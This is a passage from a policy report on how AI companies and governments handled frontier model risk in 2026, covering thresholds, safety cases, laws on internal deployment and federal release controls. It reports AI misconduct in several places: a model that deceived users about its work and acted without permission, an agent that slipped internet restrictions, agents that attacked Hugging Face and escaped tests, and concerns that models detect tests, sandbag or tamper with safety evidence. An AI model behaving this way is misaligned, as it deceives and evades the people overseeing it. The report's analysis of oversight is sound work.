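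METR reviewed that argument and did not think it supported the conclusion. METR considered the staff survey weak evidence about risk, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. But by then Opus 4.6 had been public for some time. METR's own tests, and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a whole field, indicated that it could not do so. METR therefore agreed that the risk was very low. A second version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, took account of changes that Anthropic planned to make and still found the argument inadequate.

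By August, the main question was the possibility METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking. In its new report, published on 14 August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic still publicly put its research speed-up at less than twofold.

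The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration factor of 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

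Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimates varied far more than that depending on the method of analysis. The public statement therefore reported the central estimate fairly but conveyed the uncertainty around it poorly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold.

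METR's view had no formal effect, because a model is "highly capable" under the policy only if Anthropic concludes that it is. If Anthropic had concluded this in August, it still would not have had to stop anything unless one of the two competitive situations applied. The outside review would have changed most clearly. If the report's redactions were significant, a reviewer would have had to see every section with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic would have asked for public comments within 30 days. METR's review of the section on automated research actually appeared nearly twelve weeks after the report. METR had reviewed the misalignment section two weeks earlier, on different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the internal report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed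 its publication, though Anthropic made no redactions.

The delay matters more than the exact speedup factor. METR delivered its judgement on the July models 113 days after the date the judgement applied to. If research is running at double speed, 113 days brings more than seven months of progress at the old pace. A review with this delay can correct the public record and influence the next decision, but it comes too late to affect whether the company uses the model under review.

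The August report covered Mythos 5 and a stronger internal model that Anthropic called "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly. In early November, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its planned public share offering that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. After reading the policy alongside METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

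In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz predicted that if a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. If a model stays below the threshold but is obviously risky, he expects the company to act as if it had crossed. He would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even when a crossing seems not to matter. His prediction implies that the company's general impression of the danger influences the decision much more than the written threshold does. The 2026 record is compatible with that. Anthropic's July revision addressed a real ambiguity, but the company chose the reading that is harder to meet, a week before the date on which METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed the threshold.

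### OpenAI's cancelled release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. It was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help.

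Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the company scrapped the release because of the model's behaviour. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It was also more prone to going ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

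In another part of the interview, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI因安全担忧取消发布GPT-6.1 Astra新模型* (2026), Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and making it persistent enough to finish a job when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, but it still fell short on safety and alignment. OpenAI announced the cancellation a day before its annual developer conference, where it had previously presented new models, so it gave up an obvious commercial opportunity.

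OpenAI did not mention AI research or a capability threshold in these reasons. A capability threshold is about what a model can do, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it tends to behave, so a company that checked only for dangerous capabilities could have released it. The case is good evidence that a frontier company will sometimes cancel a valuable product when its tests go badly. It is much weaker evidence of restraint on AI research, because OpenAI's decision was about public release and the company said it would keep building more capable models.

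A separate incident did interrupt development. In the week before the cancellation, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models after an AI agent got around the company's internet restrictions and sent a query to a public chatbot. A new monitoring system flagged the event within 15 minutes, and the pause was still in force when the company cancelled the release. Again, the company was responding to something an agent had done, and it could act quickly because the event was easy to recognise. A gradual rise in the pace of research does not involve a single, easily recognised event of this kind.

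### Thresholds and safety cases

A threshold lets a company continue until someone shows that its model has a given capability. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, which must present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe to use in a given way. The difference is greatest when the evidence is poor. If every test is saturated and nobody can tell what a model can do, the company can continue under a threshold but must stop if a safety case is required.

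The 2025 paper *Bare Minimum Mitigations* is an early attempt to tie safeguards to thresholds. It came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. Clymer and colleagues set the first threshold at the point where a company would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents in its software research than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. They recommend that by then the company should thoroughly understand how its models are trained, tested and assured to be safe, even if AI does most of that work. It should also be able to detect agents that misuse its computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.

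Their second threshold is the point where AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. By then, companies should be promptly telling their governments about any potentially catastrophic risks from accelerated research, and protecting their software from theft by the most capable attackers and by the AI systems themselves.

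Clymer and colleagues call their two thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and they intend the four safeguards to be ready before a company reaches the relevant threshold. They estimated that most of the safety practices needed more than two years of preparation. About eighteen months later, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to cross its own threshold. The two sets of thresholds measure different things, but the comparison suggests that a company that waits until it crosses a threshold to start preparing a safeguard may start years too late.

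Anthropic has moved towards safety cases since 2024, when it replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that its models were sufficiently far from each threshold. It now says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It recommends that companies across the industry make "a strong argument" that risk is contained, ideally with independent bodies deciding which arguments are adequate.

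The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report is an example of such an argument. It makes eight claims, several of which have sub-claims. One claim is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that Anthropic has failed to notice. Four lines of evidence support it: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how these models were trained, and tests of their conduct. Anthropic judges that two of these make hidden misalignment "unlikely" and that the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely".

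The overall verdict is therefore stronger than any single piece of evidence for it, which is reasonable only if the pieces would not all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of four checks would miss a badly misaligned model a quarter of the time. If the checks are independent, all four would miss it once in 256 times. If they all fail because of the same weakness, such as the model recognising when it is being tested, the chance stays at one in four. Anthropic lists this weakness as a limitation of its argument and notes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

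Automated research makes this problem worse, because AI may produce much of the evidence in the safety case. Anthropic's policy says that, once a model crosses the AI-research threshold, analysts should consider whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence. Clymer and colleagues advise companies not to rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of its own models. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it adds little assurance against a model that conceals information.

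The same concern is the main argument for requiring a safety case before internal use as well as before release. Anthropic warns that models a company uses heavily could tamper with the evidence about whether their successors are safe. Google DeepMind's framework applies this reasoning to large-scale internal deployment, but only after a model has reached one of the framework's thresholds.

### Objections to safety cases

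In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Westover (2026) argues against making safety cases the main method of slowing AI down. In the system he considers, before deploying a model, a company must convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape control. If the auditors are unconvinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns.

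One of his two main objections is that this acts too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to stop near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should slow down earlier, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. He also argues that even if a magic box could always tell whether deploying a model would do direct harm, blocking only those deployments would be a mistake. A company could discover methods for building a dangerous model, and a foreign state could steal them, without the company deploying anything dangerous. Rivals and other governments would also find a promise to stop later harder to believe than slowing down now. And because bad behaviour in tests could stop a company's work, the rule would discourage it from running the tests most likely to reveal such behaviour.

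A broader safety case would answer part of this. The one Anthropic recommends for highly capable models has to show that theft of a model's weights (the trained parameters needed to run it) would not make catastrophe significantly more likely. But a thief who took the training methods could build a similar model without the weights. The safety case also wouldn't settle the point about timing, because even a perfect assessment of today's model doesn't establish how much time a company needs to prepare for the next one.

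Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The easiest safety case is that a model is too weak to do much harm, and that argument stops working as models improve. He argues that auditors would then have to make a complicated and disputed judgement under strong pressure to let development continue. He expects them to approve dangerous models, so that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Without a clear standard, auditors could also favour some companies over others.

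The METR reviews show that judging a safety argument is difficult and that skilled people disagree about what the evidence establishes. They don't show auditors giving way, since METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in February and its wording in August. But METR's criticism could not block anything. Nobody has yet seen how an auditor behaves when a negative verdict would halt a frontier company's development, which is the situation Westover's prediction is about.

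He is also concerned, though less so, about the opposite danger, that auditors might hold up development for too long, which would delay AI's benefits and could let an adversary build powerful AI first. February's report shows how that could happen. Had METR been the auditor in such a system and judged only the written argument, it would have had grounds to stop Opus 4.6, even though it agreed that the model posed very little risk. Auditors who are allowed to look beyond the company's argument avoid that error, but they do so by making the sort of open-ended judgement that Westover distrusts.

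Westover still wants people to assess risk, and hopes that risk assessment will become a mature science. Until it does, he would rather have rules that don't depend on judging a particular model, such as a six-month wait before a new model may do AI research or a limit on the computing power used for that research. He thinks the Hugging Face attack and other recent security incidents are already enough evidence that developing AI at full speed is unsafe. On that view, companies should have to slow down even if their models haven't failed a test.

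## What the laws in force cover

Companies cannot change laws at will, as they can their voluntary safety frameworks. Four laws now contain rules for frontier models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act and the EU's AI Act. The Californian and European laws are in force, and the other two start to apply on 1 January 2027.

Suppose a company trains a model that doubles the speed of its research but never sells it. Whether a law restrains that company depends on whether the law covers internal deployment, treats faster AI research as a risk, and lets anyone stop the company from using the model.

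Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, raised this problem before any of the three states had passed its law. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued that AI companies would first use their most advanced systems internally and might never release some of them. A company that had automated the work of its AI researchers, its scarcest and most valuable staff, might prefer to sell less access to its systems and use them more itself. Their main worries were that a model secretly pursuing its own goals might end up doing research on its successors, and that a company might accumulate great power without anyone outside noticing.

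Stix and colleagues read more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU. In most of them, "deploy" could be interpreted to cover more than public release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. The three states have since ruled out that interpretation by defining deployment as making a model available to a third party, and they address internal use in separate clauses.

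### The three state laws

The state laws use the same test to determine which developers they cover. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained such a model and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Law | Start date | Scope | Duties that affect internal use | Regulator and maximum penalty |
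|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue | Follow a published framework that covers internal use; send regular summaries of risk assessments; report critical incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services; $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Same, but report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | Department of Financial Services; $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
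| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue | Same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | General-purpose models, presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue test | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | European Commission; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

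SB 53 mainly requires a company to write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), the framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The company chooses its own thresholds and decides what happens when a model crosses one.

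California can therefore enforce a company's promises but doesn't dictate what they are. If OpenAI put its commitment to halt development at the "Critical" level into its statutory framework, the state could sue it for continuing. If a company's framework promises only a report, the state can insist only on the report. The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

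No duty in SB 53 depends on how much a model speeds up AI research. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A model that doubles the speed of research is covered by this definition only if it makes such an incident more likely, and the company itself judges whether it does. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

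The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. If nobody is hurt and the damage is not catastrophic, the developer must report it only if the model deceived the developer to subvert its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody has reported injuries from the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably have depended on whether the agents' conduct counted as that kind of deception.

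California's legislature considered stronger terms, but amendments listed in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Companies now send the state confidential summaries of their internal-use assessments instead of publishing the assessments. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading companies.

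New York came closer to a power to stop a model from being deployed. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, by the law firm Hunton. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the prohibition and brought the Act into line with California's.

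As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even internally, without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the regulator has no ground under the Act for refusing a complete one because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

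New York's rulemaking power may matter more. The new office within the Department of Financial Services can consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It could plausibly use this power to make companies report how much AI speeds up their research, without a new law. A company also needs the office's consent to send its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months. In California, the company can set any reasonable schedule itself.

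Illinois added a requirement for outside audits in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted versions of the company's published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. That access would have helped readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic, although the company may redact the public copy of the audit report. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, but does not decide whether the framework is strict enough or the model is safe.

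Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because the leading developers operate in all three states. That standard may not be secure, because a federal executive order of December 2025 directed agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

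### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between an AI system, such as a coding agent, and the general-purpose model inside it. The Act covers a system once someone puts it into service, including for the provider's "own use", but it covers a general-purpose model only once someone places it on the market. A company that uses a model for its own research without selling it does not seem to have placed it on the market.

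Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, nevertheless think the Act covers most such models. They rely on Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), which sets out arguments for and against this view. To do research, a model needs tools, access to code, and computers to run experiments on. Once the company connects the model to these, the model is part of a system that the company puts into service for its own use. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, provides that a model built into its provider's own system in this way should count as placed on the market.

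The main counter-argument comes from the same recital, which exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could claim that AI research is such a process. A regulator could reply that the research is essential to the company's next product, and that under the recital's next sentence models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The regulator's argument seems stronger. But the recital also excludes models that a company uses solely for research, development and prototyping before placing them on the market, although the company must comply if it markets them later. This exclusion gives a company that never sells its model another defence. Recitals only guide the interpretation of the articles, however, and Kwon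 and Casper regard key boundaries of the Act's scope as untested.

Location also matters, because the Act's definition refers to own use in the Union. The definition plausibly applies if a company's staff in Dublin use the model, but probably does not if only staff in San Francisco use it, on American computers. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the Union. A regulator might argue that a new model sold in Europe is an output of the system that helped to build it, but that would be a very broad reading of "output".

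Two research exclusions in the articles make the question harder. One of them, Article 2(8), excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Kwon and Casper read this as covering only work that comes before any deployment, including internal deployment. On that reading, a company may experiment freely on a new model, but the exclusion ends when the model starts doing useful work. When that work is developing another model, a company could say that everything its AI does is research on the successor, which is not yet on the market. The better reading separates research on a model from research by a model, because the model doing the research is already in use even though its successor is still in development.

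Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this exemption is meant for tools such as models given deliberate faults for safety researchers to study. A system used to speed up the development of commercial models should not qualify, because its purpose is to help make a product. It would be especially hard to argue that a general-purpose model is "solely" for research if it also writes the company's ordinary software.

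For models within the Act's scope, the details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. The Code is the only one of these legal instruments that deals directly with automated AI research. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a capability companies should consider when identifying systemic risks, and a model's self-improvement as one possible source of a loss of control. But it sets no speed-up at which a company must stop. Signatories define their own risk tiers and criteria for accepting a risk. Kwon and Casper warn that a company could classify its internal environment as low-risk and apply weaker safeguards there.

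The code requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But a company must provide the Model Report, the code's most informative document, which contains detailed evaluation results, only when it places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for purely internal models, regulators would mostly see the company's high-level framework. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, it should trigger the report too, and if it doesn't, the code may not apply to the model at all.

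The Commission has powers that no American state has under these laws. Under Articles 92 and 93 of the Act as adopted in 2024, it can evaluate a general-purpose model and ask the provider to restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Those measures would achieve little against a model that was never for sale, but Article 93 also lets the Commission ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk to the Union if an evaluation gives rise to serious and substantiated concern about it. The measures requested could in principle include limits on internal use, if the Act covers the model.

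### How internal use escapes oversight

Kwon and Casper compared SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU AI Act with its code of practice, and a proposed federal law. They trace the weaknesses they found to an assumption borrowed from product regulation, that a company develops a product before selling it and the danger begins with the sale. But internal models can be more dangerous than the public versions. Companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and may let them change code, start training runs or direct other AI systems.

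California and New York require companies to describe how they review a model before using it "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word, which leaves the scope of the laws unclear. It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use, or how much the company relies on the results. Fifty researchers who use a model to choose every experiment might affect AI progress more than 5,000 employees who use it to draft emails.

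The timing of assessments leaves another gap. A public product tends to have stable versions because customers need them, whereas a company can alter an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools throughout February. By March its abilities may have changed greatly, but the company may have judged each change too small to disclose. The EU's code handles this better than the state laws do because new tools or more computing power can trigger a reassessment, but the provider still decides whether a change is material. Quarterly summaries also become less useful as research speeds up.

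The information gap is the hardest to close. Users, journalists and competitors all examine a public model, but nobody outside the company sees an internal one. A regulator may have the power to demand data about a model but no reason to suspect it exists. New York's disclosure statements help a little because they identify the companies, though not the models. The summaries companies send to the states do not have to include the underlying test results. When Kwon and Casper published their analysis in January 2026, neither state law they studied provided for independent verification. The Illinois audit partly provides it, but a model put into use in December 2026 could do research for more than a year before the audit requirement begins.

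Kwon and Casper give three reasons why such gaps persist. First, the line between development and use is hard to measure when a model does both at once, so lawmakers may exempt too little research and burden harmless experiments, or exempt so much that companies can call anything research. Second, a company racing for the lead has reason to skimp on security measures that would slow it down, even though a powerful internal model is an attractive target for thieves. Third, regulators need information that companies have good reasons to keep secret, since a leak could hand years of work to a competitor.

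Governments can inspect confidential work before a product reaches the market, and they already do so in other industries. American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their plans to the government before they begin clinical trials. A government might still struggle to recruit people who understand frontier AI, since most of them work for the companies it would be inspecting.

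Kwon and Casper set out several ways to close the gaps without recommending any one of them:

- A law could apply to a model because of what it does, for example if the company relies on it for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. That would catch a research model whatever the company called it, but regulators would depend on the company to describe its use honestly.
- A law could instead set a limit on the total computing power a company spends on running a model before it must comply. This is easier to verify but follows risk less closely. A few well-chosen experiments can speed up research more than a great deal of routine coding.
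- Dangerous capabilities or a pattern of incidents could trigger an assessment. Companies might then train their models to do badly on the tests, and lawmakers would have to keep the list of capabilities up to date.
- Companies could keep logs that regulators inspect, or hand over full test results in confidence. Both would give regulators better information, but they cost money and require secure facilities and expert staff.

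All of these depend on penalties that companies take seriously. Kwon and Casper mention fines scaled to revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal models, and a ban on releasing products until the company's internal use complies with the law. The ban could work even against a company that keeps its best model to itself, because it still has other products to sell. But a regulator has to discover the violation, and an employee may be the only person able to report it. California and Illinois protect staff who are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer with other duties who notices a problem may not be protected. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

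### Applying the laws to one company

Suppose the company that doubled its research speed is based in California, has offices in New York and Chicago, and earns well over $500 million a year. Its model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

In California, the company would not need anyone's approval to use the model extensively in-house, but it would have to follow its own framework when deciding to do so. It would have to include any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use in its next confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services. It would not have to mention the doubling unless it had treated the doubling as relevant in its assessment. It would not have to publish a report about the model, because that duty arises only when a company deploys a model to third parties.

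From January 2027, the company would also have to file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois if it developed or operated the model there, but these would not describe the model. New York would receive the same kind of risk summary as California. Illinois summaries also appear to begin in 2027, since the text gives no later start date for them. From 2028, the Illinois auditor could find that the company had skipped a review its framework required, and the Attorney General could then seek up to $1 million for a first violation. Even then, the Illinois Act would not authorise the state to order the company to stop using the model.

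The EU might have no authority if the company used the model only in the United States. If staff in the EU used it, the Commission could argue that the Act applied, evaluate the model and ask for measures to reduce any serious systemic risk. This is the only way under the four laws that officials could demand that the company limit its internal use, and it depends on a contested reading of the Act.

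The outcome also depends on how the company trained the model. If the model had reached the same ability with 5 × 10²⁵ operations through better methods, it would be outside all three state laws, however much it sped up research, but still above the EU's threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it.

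## Government power to stop a release

None of the three state laws lets officials take a model off the market. But in June 2026 the federal government used rules meant for exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it persuaded OpenAI to delay the general release of one of its own models. Congress had not passed a licensing law, and President Trump had just signed an executive order that expressly declined to create a licensing requirement.

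### The June executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It grew out of Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) by Adam Conner, head of technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

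The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

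The order relies on the president's general authority and cites no particular statute. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have made the process compulsory without one, and that courts would have quickly stopped any attempt. The order rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, observes that the order supplies a government test of when a model has become dangerous, which a compulsory system would need.

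That test measures hacking, so the order would not cover a model that tripled the speed of AI research but was poor at hacking. The order probably does cover many models that speed up research, because hacking and AI research both depend on coding skill. But a hacking score would not give officials an estimate of the research speed-up or a reason to act on one.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

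Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use, on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular item. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or transferring them to any foreign person, wherever that person was.

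Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for all users that evening and argued that it had no choice. A public online service cannot easily check every user's nationality, so a ban on foreign users was in practice a ban on everyone. The company's less powerful models stayed available.

The government did not publish the letter. Anthropic said the letter cited "national security authorities", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the defence think tank RUSI, attributes the letter to concern about technologies essential to national security and to a disagreement over a suspected jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that adversaries might exploit. The reported concern was therefore misuse by hostile users, not Anthropic's use of the models to build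 better ones.

The legal basis was doubtful. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, but a model's answers do not exist until someone asks for them. According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, the bureau that administers the rules holds that "potential access" to such outputs does not count as releasing them. The Commerce Department could have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, but the category for model weights was to come from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

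Commerce first authorised release to specific trusted partners and then, on 30 June, told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. The standoff lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) that it was not immediately clear what changes or assurances had satisfied officials. Other developers therefore could not learn from the episode what would get a model blocked or unblocked.

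The letter did restrict some internal use, because Anthropic's foreign employees lost access, as other companies' did, whatever they used the models for. But it gave Anthropic's American staff no reason to stop using the models, even to build the next ones. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reports that Anthropic's researchers were using Fable and Mythos to automate much of their work at the time, while safeguards in Fable prevented customers from using it for frontier AI development. Taking Fable off the market therefore did little to slow AI research at other companies. Anthropic's research may have slowed because some researchers lost access, but that would have been a side effect of a rule about nationality.

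The timing also suggests that research ability was not the concern. Commerce lifted its controls two weeks before the date by which METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, offered it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news", since the company had been planning an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also objected to making such a process "the long-term default". The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites.

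This delay had no stated legal basis beyond a request, and OpenAI mentioned the request in its published explanation but did not name a danger. Conner argues that the export controls worked as an implicit threat because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued similarly on the day of the preview that the June order had in effect made approval compulsory before release. The sequence of events supports this reading but does not prove it, because a company that wants good relations with the government might also agree to a short delay. The restriction applied to OpenAI's customers and did not stop the company from using GPT-5.6 for its own research.

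The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Techdirt, citing Axios, reported that officials gave staff from leading AI companies an overview at the White House but would not disclose the testing criteria or which models the framework covers. It reportedly excludes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, reported that outsiders still could not establish which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

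Conner calls the arrangement "de facto licensing", while accepting that no single step in it creates a licensing regime. The term fits what happened in June and July, when two leading companies could not offer their newest models to the public until officials agreed. But an ordinary licensing system also has published criteria, and usually deadlines and a right of appeal. Without published criteria, a company preparing a release in 2026 had to guess what officials wanted, and nobody outside can tell whether the government now considers a model's ability to do AI research as well as its ability to hack.

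### The White House Accord

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September, after a summer in which AI agents repeatedly escaped from tests. The name is misleading, because an executive order issued the same day told agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The accord is voluntary and gives officials no new legal power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that on 3 December the White House task force responsible for the accord gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the deadline applies to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which must also form internal safety teams by then. Minimum standards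 for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Those standards do not exist yet, but they could cover how companies use models for AI research, which the interventions of June and July did not. If an auditor found that a company had ignored them, someone would need the power to act on the finding, and a voluntary agreement does not create that power.

### Three federal proposals

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up a system of evaluations. None would override stronger state laws. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, except for the last entry, which comes from the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July.

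| Proposal | Who tests | What the government decides | Internal deployment |
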